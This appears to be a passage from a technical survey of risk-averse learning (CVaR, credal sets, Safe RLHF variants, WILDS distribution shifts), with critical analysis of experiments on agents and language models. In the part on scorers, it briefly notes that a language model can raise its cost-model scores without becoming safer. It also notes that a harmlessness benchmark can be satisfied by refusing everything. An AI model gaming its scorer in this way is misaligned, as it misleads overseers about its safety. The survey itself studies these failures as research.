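Luo and Delage ran each method ten times on a maze, a moon landing and a pole-balancing task, with batches of only 20 episodes. At $\alpha$ = 10%, the standard method learns from at most two episodes per batch, and it failed in the maze. The quantile method quickly settled on the long path. Return capping earned high returns but did not always find that path. However, Luo and Delage appear to have set its cap at the theoretically correct value, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes, so the comparison may be unfair to return capping.

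In the moon landing, touching down on the right adds a random reward with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. Only the quantile method came close to always landing on the left. But an agent that ignores risk could also land on the left, because the extra reward on the right averages zero. Mead and colleagues had criticised an earlier test for this reason and added 70 points for landing on the right. The worst 20% of the extra rewards then average −70, so landing on the right is better by the mean but worse by CVaR. Their method learned to land on the left in this version too.

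### A plan that changes midway

The CVaR of the total return has another problem in tasks with several steps, because the plan that looks best at the start may not look best later. Suppose a delivery robot finds its road clear in 90% of episodes and has no loss. In the other 10%, the road is blocked, and the robot can either wait, for a guaranteed loss of 5, or take a detour, which has a 90% chance of a loss of 2 and a 10% chance of a loss of 20.

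At the start, with $\alpha$ = 10%, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those with a blocked road. The CVaR is therefore the mean loss on a blocked road, which is 3.8 for the detour and 5 for waiting, so the robot plans to take the detour. If it recalculates CVaR at 10% after reaching a blocked road, it decides to wait, because the worst tenth of detours lose 20 and waiting loses 5. A robot that recalculates like this has a CVaR of 5 when judged from the start, although it could have had 3.8 by following its original plan.

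*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the general problem, known as time inconsistency. A decision maker can consider one option riskier than another in every situation that might arise tomorrow, yet consider it less risky today. This rules out dynamic programming, the standard method of solving the last step first and working backwards.

One solution is to evaluate risk only at the start and keep to the plan, which is known as static or precommitted CVaR. As *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) explains, this amounts to adjusting $\alpha$ along the way. The robot would use 10% at the start and 100% on a blocked road, where it minimises its mean loss. In general, the right adjustment depends on what has happened so far. Return capping therefore adds the rewards already earned to the state, while Luo and Delage settle for simpler policies that depend only on the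 current state.

The other solution is nested CVaR. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes how to calculate it. We apply CVaR to the last step, add the result to the reward of the step before, apply CVaR again, and continue back to the start. On a blocked road, the detour has a CVaR of 20 and waiting has a CVaR of 5. Applying CVaR to the first step leaves both numbers unchanged, because the worst tenth of first steps all lead to a blocked road.

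| Rule at α = 10% | Detour, judged at the start | Waiting, judged at the start | Plan at the start | Choice on a blocked road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, keeping to the plan | 3.8 | 5 | Detour | Detour |
| Static, recalculated midway | 3.8 | 5 | Detour | Wait |
| Nested | 20 | 5 | Wait | Wait |

Nested CVaR keeps decisions consistent over time, but it becomes more cautious with every step. In the reweighting picture, an adversary may make bad outcomes ten times as common at the first step and ten times as common again at the second, so a loss of 20 that occurs in 1% of episodes becomes certain. With six such steps, the adversary can put all the weight on one episode in a million. Dividing the same task into more steps can also change the robot's decision, which makes it hard to say what a nested $\alpha$ of 10% means. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and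 Planning* (2023) notes as an advantage that the best policy under nested CVaR depends only on the current state, so dynamic programming works.

Static CVaR is easier to interpret, but it can produce behaviour that a safety engineer would dislike. The robot accepts a 10% chance of losing 20 once the road is blocked. It is also careless when the road is clear. If it wasted 2 points in every such episode, its CVaR at the start would still be 3.8, because those losses would not add to the average of the worst tenth.

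Which measure is better depends partly on who makes the later decisions. If people will recalculate the risk midway, a static measure can underestimate it. In a two-stage example from finance, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) found that static CVaR underestimated by 6% the capital that an option seller needed. However, time consistency alone does not show that a policy is cautious enough. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows how to construct, for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, a nested measure under which it is time consistent.

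*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost in a single period for a system that runs indefinitely, such as a factory machine, once it has settled down. The measure does not distinguish scattered bad hours from consecutive ones, so it would treat one bad hour in every hundred the same as ten in a row in every thousand, though the difference could matter a great deal in a hospital.

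### A hazard with no recorded crash

All these agents learn from episodes in which the hazard sometimes occurs. Löhr and colleagues studied an agent whose data may not contain a single crash. The agent drives across a small grid. It loses 1 point per step, gains 40 for reaching the goal, and loses 8 for a crash, which ends the drive. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it crash. Its expected return is 20.4. A safe detour takes 26 steps and always returns 14.

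The agent cannot experiment, so it plans from a fixed dataset with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell. A CVaR agent that uses point estimates takes a cell's crash probability to be the share of its observations with a crash. If no cell on a route has a recorded crash, the agent estimates that the route has no crash risk. With one observation of each hazard cell, there is a 73% chance that the three on a straight route have no recorded crashes. With eight observations of each, the chance falls to 8%.

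With $\alpha$ = 10%, this agent prefers the short route when it estimates that the total crash probability is below about 4%. It therefore drives into the hazard until the data contain a crash, and then usually switches to the detour. An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route in most cases, even with plenty of data.

The third agent uses a credal set for each cell, containing the crash probabilities under which the observations are at least 15% as likely as under the best fit. After $k$ observations without a crash, the highest plausible probability is $1 - 0.15^{1/k}$, which is 85% for one observation, 21% for eight and 9% for twenty. The agent then chooses its route $\pi$ by putting the worst plausible probabilities into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula:

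$$\min_{\pi,\,t}\;\Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\max_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} E_p\big[\max(L_\pi - t,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

Here $L_\pi$ is the negative of the route's return, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all plausible combinations of crash probabilities. After eight observations of each hazard cell without a crash, a 51% chance of crashing on the short route is still plausible, so the agent takes the detour. The agent never crashed, however few observations it had.

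A larger map gave the same result. Its shortcut crosses twelve hazard cells, and 13.5% of drives along it end in a crash. The CVaR agent with point estimates took the shortcut in every run with up to 67 observations of each hazard cell and in 73% of runs with 90. The agent became safe only at 167 observations. The agent with credal sets avoided the shortcut from the first observation.

The hazard was real on both maps, so neither test measured how much return the agent loses by avoiding a safe route. If the hazard cells on the small map were harmless, the short route would always return 32, and taking the detour would lose 18 points per drive. Even after 50 crash-free observations of each cell, a total crash probability of about 11% would remain plausible, so the agent would still avoid the route. As Löhr and colleagues acknowledge, their agent also prefers the detour only if the detour's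 cells have been sampled often enough to look safe, as they were in this dataset.

### Triage and corrupted medical images

For a classifier, no two inputs are exactly alike, so the method has to decide which training examples are similar to a new one. Löhr and colleagues compare inputs using the internal features of a trained neural network. Each training example gets a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its similarity to the new input. The weights for each class, divided by the total weight $e$, give a local estimate $\hat p$ of the class probabilities. The credal set contains every distribution $p$ with

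$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) \le \frac{\log(1/c)}{e}$$

where $c$ is the plausibility level, 15% in the driving task. The less the training data resemble the new input, the smaller $e$ is and the larger the set becomes.

The highest plausible failure rate depends heavily on $c$. With a total weight of 20 and no failures, it drops from the 14% calculated earlier for $c$ = 5% to 0.26% at $c$ = 95%, the level used in the triage experiment. With a total weight of 0.1, it is still 40% at $c$ = 95%. The higher level therefore protects mainly against inputs unlike anything in the training data, and much less against a rare danger among familiar inputs.

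In the triage simulation, patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis, and the system can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The simulation assigns a cost of 20 to sending a septic patient home and 8 to admitting a healthy one. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the training data contain only about six of these patients. An ordinary classifier had a CVaR of 10.2, worse than the 8 from admitting everyone. The credal method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the CVaR rule to point estimates also reduced the CVaR, but the mean cost was about three times as high because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

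When the training data included 30 of the unusual septic patients instead of six, the ordinary classifier's CVaR fell to 7.4 and the credal method's to 6.49. Another type of credal set did slightly better, at 6.36. Credal sets helped most when data were scarce, and collecting 24 more cases provided much of the same benefit.

The researchers also trained networks on microscope images of tissue and blood cells, then tested them on images with five levels of corruption. As corruption increased and accuracy fell on the blood-cell images, the credal sets grew considerably, while those of earlier methods barely changed. On the tissue images, the method's CVaR was equal to or lower than that of the risk-averse alternatives, including Ada-CVaR, at every level of corruption, and its advantage grew as corruption increased. Its mean loss was slightly higher than theirs on mildly corrupted images and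 lower on badly corrupted ones.

These results use log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under the Brier score, which has a maximum of 2, the advantage grew much less with corruption. A forecast that gives every class the same probability also has a good CVaR under log loss, though a poor mean. The lower tail loss shows that the network became less confident when it should have, which could help a doctor decide when to ignore it. It does not show that the network recognised more of the damaged images.

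The method was much better than earlier ones at detecting completely unfamiliar images. The network trained on blood cells was more uncertain about a breast scan than about a blood-cell image 98% of the time. With the other credal methods, this happened less than 10% of the time, so they were usually more confident about the scan.

### From small simulations to deployed systems

A small simulation can reveal a flaw in an algorithm. The zero update in the maze follows from the formula for the CVaR policy gradient, and it would also occur in a large system if enough episodes tied for the lowest return. A simulation also lets researchers change one component at a time. The two CVaR agents in the driving task differed only in whether they used credal sets, so the sets explain the difference in crashes.

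Accident rates from such simulations are weak evidence about deployed systems. The agent in the driving task had a 0% accident rate only because it always chose a detour on which crashes were impossible. Return capping succeeded in all six maze runs, but a method that works 61% of the time would also succeed in all six about one time in twenty.

Researchers also choose or modify tasks so that caution makes a visible difference. Luo and Delage left out two simulated walking robots because agents could earn high returns by wandering near the starting point, which made it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would mean. They consider designing meaningful tests a research problem in itself. In most real tasks, nobody has marked the dangerous zone or confirmed that the reward reflects the harm.

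Greenberg and colleagues also used small agents, with a linear model for the maze and a network with a single middle layer of 32 neurons for the car. The car trained for 200,000 simulated episodes of up to 30 seconds each, or up to about 1,700 hours of driving. Developers of a real car would have to do most of this training in a simulator to avoid injuring people, and the CVaR they measured there would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of how other drivers behave.

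## Experiments on language models

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so developers can treat it as an agent whose actions are tokens and whose episode is a whole response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to supply the rewards. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples of good responses. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. If the reward model scores two responses at $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ to solve

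$$\max_\pi \; E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from the first stage. The second term penalises drift away from that model, which discourages responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The first term is an average, so ordinary RLHF can hide rare bad responses just as average-loss training does.

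### Safe responses that offset harmful ones

A single reward for helpfulness and harmlessness has to trade one off against the other. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them by training a cost model on people's judgements of harm. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. Reinforcement learning then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit, such as zero.

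Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a model can meet this limit on expected cost with one response that has a cost of −10 and another that has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, but the second response is harmful. In Varshney's terms, harm begins at a threshold, so lowering a response's cost from −2 to −10 makes nobody safer, but the limit then allows another response's cost to rise by the same amount.

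This happens in practice. After Safe RLHF, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit, but the cost model classified 23% of its responses as harmful. In another run, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost limit did not make it safer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the model meets its limit, but the limit still applies to expected cost, so low-cost responses can still offset harmful ones.

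Peng and colleagues instead penalise $E[\max(C,0)]$, where $C$ is the cost, so a very safe response counts the same as a barely safe one. On the Llama model, this reduced the share of harmful responses to 8.5%, and responses were slightly more helpful than before training. The penalty is the excess term in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with the threshold $t$ fixed at zero. It therefore covers every harmful response, and there is no tail fraction to choose. This seems to suit cost models with a meaningful zero.

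A limit on the mean cost would be weak even if costs were never negative. In that case, if the mean is at most $m$, at most a share $m/\tau$ of responses can cost more than $\tau$. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, show that the share can come arbitrarily close to this bound. For example, a mean limit of 0.5 still allows almost 10% of responses to cost more than 5.

### Training on the worst responses

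Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, brought CVaR into RLHF. Their algorithm needs only one reward model, and it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it can already produce some good responses.
2. In each round, draw a batch of $B$ prompts, generate a response to each, and calculate the returns.
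3. In the early rounds, train on the whole batch.
4. Then use fewer responses each round, always keeping those with the lowest returns, until only $\alpha B$ are left.
5. Continue with the worst $\alpha B$ responses until training ends.

The first and third steps guard against the blindness to success that Greenberg and colleagues found in simulated agents. Chaudhary and colleagues update the model with PPO, which compares each return with a prediction. PPO can therefore make a response more likely if it did better than predicted, even if it was among the worst in the batch. The standard CVaR gradient never does this. The drawback is that the update no longer follows the exact gradient of CVaR.

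They tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. In one task the model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and in two others, continue online comments without being toxic. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Model | Original model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
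|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Movie reviews | GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The toxicity results are the clearest, because the gaps of 0.36 and 0.27 are several times the variation between training runs. The movie-review result is less certain than the gap of 0.72 suggests, because that gap is only about twice its standard error. Each method had three runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Chaudhary and colleagues could run each method only once, and a time limit stopped training after 70% of the data. The gap of 0.40 between those single runs could easily be due to chance.

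Risk aversion also made the text slightly less natural. Perplexity measures how little probability a model assigns to a fixed piece of ordinary text, here positive reviews, so lower is better. It was 47.4 with risk-averse RLHF and 44.3 with ordinary RLHF.

These scores are averages over the responses to difficult prompts, not the CVaR of all responses. They show that the model usually handled difficult prompts better, but the averages could still mask a few terrible responses.

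Chaudhary and colleagues report that the method also beat ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 40% to 20%, the mean reward on 5,000 test samples rose from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. The improvement over ordinary RLHF is surprising because, if ordinary RLHF had found the best policy for its own objective, no other policy could score higher on that objective. Ordinary RLHF may have fallen short of that policy, and extra training on difficult prompts may have helped. Or the risk-averse model may have drifted further from the original model, which raises the reward but also raises the penalty for drift, which the reward figures leave out. The higher perplexity fits the second explanation.

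### Setting α at the time of use

A medical chatbot probably needs a smaller $\alpha$ than a tool for writing fiction, and with Chaudhary and colleagues' method each would need its own training run. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model and let the user set $\alpha$ for each request.

The model has five extra sets of parameters in its attention layers, which relate tokens to each other. A small network turns $\alpha$ into five weights, and the model adds the weighted sum of the extra sets to its usual parameters. During training, each prompt comes with an $\alpha$ of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Another network predicts the threshold $t$ for that prompt and $\alpha$, so Liu and colleagues can train on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula directly instead of sorting responses. These additions increased the number of parameters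 by about 1% and the training time by 8%.

They compared the adjustable model with separate models that they trained by Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each at a fixed $\alpha$. The table gives CVaR at two levels that were not used to train the adjustable model. As with agents' returns, CVaR here is the average of the lowest scores. The movie-review score is a classifier's probability that the text is positive, and the harmlessness score is the negative of a cost model's output.

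| Training | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed α = 50% | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Fixed α = 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On movie reviews, training at $\alpha$ = 10% instead of 90% raised the average of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the average of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The adjustable model did about as well as the better fixed model at each level.

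The size of the trade-off is doubtful, though. The standard deviation over five runs was about 0.25, so the difference of 0.10 could be noise. The figures for the model with $\alpha$ = 90% are also inconsistent. If its worst 20% of responses average 0.29 and its worst 80% average 0.89, the 60% in between must average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.2 × 0.29)/0.6 = 1.09, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Liu and colleagues may have estimated the two averages from separate, noisy samples.

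On the harmlessness benchmark, the more cautious model, trained at 10%, scored higher than the one trained at 90% even on the worst 80% of responses, by 0.4, or about three times the standard error. The table leaves out the best fifth of responses, so it doesn't show which model had the higher overall mean. For the model trained at 90%, the published averages imply a score of about 12.3 for the fifth just below the best, so its overall mean would be at least 9.45, which may be higher than the cautious model's. If so, the cautious model did worse among responses that were already very safe, where the difference hardly matters.

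More seriously, this benchmark does not measure helpfulness, so a model can do well on both the worst 20% and the average by refusing every request. The movie-review task has no equally easy way to score well, because the model has to write something positive.

Setting the level of caution through the prompt worked badly for an untrained model, which scored 0.98 on the worst 20% of the harmlessness test, compared with 8.54 for the adjustable model. Liu and colleagues warn that anyone who can set $\alpha$ can also make the model less careful, so they recommend limiting the range of $\alpha$ in risky uses. They leave open how to choose the right value.

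Unlike Chaudhary and colleagues, Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt, over the responses the model might give, and then average over prompts. Suppose a model always gives a harmful response, with a loss of 1, to 1% of prompts and never to the others. Each prompt's CVaR is then either 1 or 0, whatever the value of $\alpha$, and the average over prompts is 0.01. If we pool all the responses instead, CVaR at $\alpha$ = 10% is 0.1. The per-prompt version therefore guards against occasional harmful responses to a prompt, but not against prompts that reliably produce harm. Löhr and colleagues raised the same objection to averaging over patients.

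### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's entire distribution of costs with that of the reference model. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold, the new model is no more likely than the reference to produce a response whose cost exceeds that threshold. If this holds, the new model's mean, CVaR at every $\alpha$, and every other spectral measure are at least as good as the reference model's.

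Strict dominance is hard to enforce, so Chittepu and colleagues use a relaxed version. Write $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{new}}$ for the two models' costs. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 \phi(p)\,\max\big(\mathrm{VaR}_p(C_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{VaR}_p(C_{\mathrm{new}}),\,0\big)\,dp \;\ge\; \kappa$$

One can picture lining up each model's responses from worst to best and comparing them rank by rank. The integral adds up the improvements, with the weights $\phi(p)$ of a spectral measure, such as equal weights for the mean or CVaR weights, which count only the worst tenth at $\alpha$ = 10%. The link to spectral measures is an identity:

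$$\rho_\phi(C_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \rho_\phi(C_{\mathrm{new}}) = \text{weighted improvements} - \text{weighted worsenings}$$

The constraint limits only the first term on the right, so a model can satisfy it while its tail gets much worse. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 0 in 95 cases out of 100 and 20 in the other five, while the new model has a cost of −20 in the 95 and 500 in the five. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.95 × 20 = 19. With CVaR weights, half of the worst tenth improves by 20, which gives 0.5 × 20 = 10. Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa$ at 10, so the new model satisfies both versions of the constraint, even though its mean cost is 6 rather than 1 and its CVaR at 10% is 240 rather than 10.

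The identity also implies that, with equal weights, the constraint is weaker than the one it was meant to replace. Any model whose mean cost is at least 10 below the reference's must have improvements of at least 10, so it passes. The constraint also does little to correct ranks where the new model is worse than the reference, because each contributes zero until the new model improves past the reference. The smoothing that Chittepu and colleagues add to make the integral easier to optimise may soften this a little. A limit on the total worsening would be closer to stochastic dominance.

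Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee holds fully only if the worsenings vanish, and that these typically approach zero by the end of training. Their results give some support for this. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The version with CVaR weights had a much lower CVaR at $\alpha$ = 10% than the reference model, so improvements outweighed worsenings in the worst tenth. However, the average over the worst tenth could improve even if the worst thousandth deteriorated.

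The next table compares several versions with Safe RLHF. The power and exponential weights rise smoothly towards the worst responses. The second column gives the share of responses to BeaverTails prompts that the cost model rated safe. The other columns use HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. GPT-4o-mini judged which model's response to these prompts was less harmful.

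| Weights | Safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |

Safe RLHF produced safe responses 93% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues write that their models consistently did better, but the versions with equal weights and VaR weights did not. CVaR weights gave the highest share of safe responses and a better tail than Safe RLHF, but also a higher mean cost and less helpful responses.

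The version with power weights has the most convincing advantage on HarmBench, since its shares varied by only two or three points between runs. The difference of 3.7 points for CVaR weights is smaller than the variation between runs. HarmBench tests whether the training carries over to unfamiliar prompts, and all the versions easily beat the model from before reinforcement learning. But the judge only picks the less harmful of two responses, so the results don't measure how harmful the worst responses are.

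### Limiting how far a model changes

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken its earlier safety training, even when the new data is harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab want to limit this effect on a set of safety examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a safe response. Let $d_i$ be the increase in the model's log loss on the response in example $i$ after fine-tuning. They want $d_i$ to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the examples. An increase of 0.1 makes the safe response about 10% less likely.

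A count of the examples above 0.1 changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot use it. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a sloping function:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + 10\,(d_i - 0.1),\; 0\big) \;\le\; 0.05$$

The expression inside the brackets simplifies to $10\,d_i$, so the increases may average at most 0.005. Improvements count as zero in this average, so they cannot offset increases elsewhere. The constraint was motivated by a limit on the frequency of damage, but it also limits the severity. Setting $t = 0$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, and CVaR is never above the formula's value at any $t$, so the worst 5% of examples worsen by at most 0.1 on average.

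At each training step, the algorithm calculates the ordinary update and checks whether it would move the model too quickly towards breaking the constraint. If so, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee is only approximate in practice because the algorithm checks small batches of examples. The guarantee also covers only the examples collected.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on a simple task, such as sorting news stories by topic, with 500 harmful examples mixed into the data. They report that the method consistently outperformed existing defences.

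Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, also control how far a model drifts from an earlier one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one relatively more likely. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for drift, which they calculate token by token with a nested risk measure such as CVaR or the entropic measure. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, their method usually reduced drift while ranking responses at least as accurately as earlier methods.

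"Risk" here means departure from the reference model, which may or may not cause harm. If the reference model already gives dangerous advice, a model that stays close to it will also give dangerous advice.

### Hard problems instead of harmful responses

The same mathematics can make a model more capable. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply group DRO to mathematics problems. They group the problems by difficulty, based on how often the model has recently solved each one in at least one of eight attempts. Ordinary training gives every problem the same weight, and much of it is therefore spent on problems the model can already solve. Their method gives more weight to groups with a high loss and moves problems between groups as the model improves.

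On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved within eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% relative to the usual method. A second method kept the weights equal but gave harder groups more of a fixed number of attempts, and achieved similar gains. The usual guarantee against distribution shift has little meaning here, because these groups are not populations that might become more common in future. The objective mainly directs effort to where the model can still learn. A tail-risk objective in a developer's training code is therefore not in itself evidence of concern for safety.

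### Scorers, scale and rare catastrophes

In most of these experiments, the model that scored harm in training also scored it in testing. A language model can learn to get better scores without becoming safer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. After Peng and colleagues' training, the cost model rated 91% of the Llama model's responses safe, but GPT-4 rated only 69% safe. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the cost model's error, but it is reason enough to distrust the higher figure. Both models rated the method safer than Safe RLHF. Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model compare responses, and the results largely confirmed their ranking of methods.

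Scoring errors also do more damage in the tail, where harmless responses wrongly scored as very harmful can displace harmful ones, much as mislabelled cases do for classifiers. A harmful response that the scorer misses may never enter the tail.

The models were also small. Liu and colleagues' main results come from a model with 70 million parameters, although they report similar findings for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. None of the experiments on harmful output used a model with more than 9 billion parameters. None of these papers reports that a developer of frontier models, the most capable ones, trains on a tail-risk measure, but a developer could do so without disclosing it.

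The tail fractions are also far larger than the rates of the failures that worry people most. Entesari and Fazlyab used 5%, Chittepu and colleagues 10%, and Chaudhary and colleagues compared values from 20% to 40%. Suppose one response in a million gives real help with a weapon and has a cost of 20. At $\alpha$ = 10% it adds 20 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002 to the CVaR, so rude or mildly harmful responses would dominate the training. Catastrophic responses would make up most of the tail only if $\alpha$ were about one in a million, and collecting 100 tail cases would then take 100 million responses. Training against milder harms may also reduce severe ones if they have similar causes, but none of these experiments measured that.

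The frequency of a prompt can also change quickly. If a prompt that produces dangerous help makes up one request in a million today and somebody posts it online, it could make up one in a thousand next week. That is a thousandfold increase, but CVaR at $\alpha$ = 10% covers increases of only up to tenfold.

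## What data on real shifts show

Researchers created most of the shifts described so far artificially, for example by pasting birds onto backgrounds or corrupting images of cells. A model that copes with artificial shifts can still fail on natural ones. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) mention a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on real satellite images. They therefore assembled ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice.

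### New hospitals, new cameras and small groups

One dataset contains about 456,000 small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and the model must detect tumour tissue. Engineers train it on some of the hospitals and test it on another, which may stain its slides differently. A second dataset has about 203,000 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 automatic cameras. The test cameras are in new places, with different light, vegetation and animals. A third has satellite images of buildings and land. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the score is the accuracy in the world region where the model does worst.

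The table compares these with CivilComments, the collection of online comments, which is scored by accuracy on the demographic group where the model does worst. The wildlife score is an average over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | What is new | Average loss, without the shift | Average loss, with the shift | Group DRO, with the shift |
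|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Satellite images | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Online comments | Share of each group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Accuracy can drop because the new cases are harder, whatever data the model was trained on. To check this for the satellite images, Koh and colleagues trained another model on a mixture that included recent images. It reached 48.6% in the worst region, so most of the drop came from the shift. For the tumour slides, the 93.2% was measured on other slides from the training hospitals, so some of the gap could be due to harder slides at the new hospital.

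Group DRO scored below average-loss training on nine of the ten datasets. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the tumour slides, for example, the gap was 1.9 points, while accuracy varied by six or seven points between runs. But on the wildlife photographs Group DRO scored seven points lower, which is well outside the variation between runs. Two methods that penalise differences between domains did no better overall.

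The exception, CivilComments, is the one dataset whose shift falls within group DRO's uncertainty set, because only the groups' shares change. A new hospital is not a mixture of the old ones, so protecting the worst of the old hospitals guarantees nothing about the new one. This difference could explain the results, although one success is weak evidence for it. Risk-averse training across domains can also help on new cameras. Eastwood and colleagues' quantile method reduced both the mean loss and the worst camera's loss on wildlife photographs, though they measured loss rather than the score used here.

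These accuracies are dated, since the networks were standard in 2021 and small compared with the pretrained models that engineers can now start from. Koh and colleagues also kept only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out several real shifts, such as changes over time in restaurant and product reviews, many of which caused only modest drops. The benchmark therefore shows how methods compare under harmful shifts, but gives little evidence of how often shifts are harmful.

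Koh and colleagues rejected one dataset that records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task is to predict whether they had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training a model specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not help. These groups were not rare, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for some groups are noisier, perhaps because of biased policing. A tail-risk objective would give these groups more weight but do little to improve accuracy on them.

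### Splitting a drop into two parts

Accuracy can fall because the inputs have changed or because the same inputs now go with different outcomes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a method by Cai and colleagues to measure how much each change contributes to the drop.

Let $P$ be the old population and $Q$ the new one. Write $R_P(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$ when outcomes follow the old relation, and $R_Q(x)$ when they follow the new one. We can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both populations, so the method constructs a shared population $S$ in which an input's density is proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. This is high only where both densities are. The rise in loss is then

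$$\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big) + \big(E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]\big) + \big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The middle bracket holds the inputs fixed and changes the relation. The outer brackets hold the relation fixed and change the inputs.

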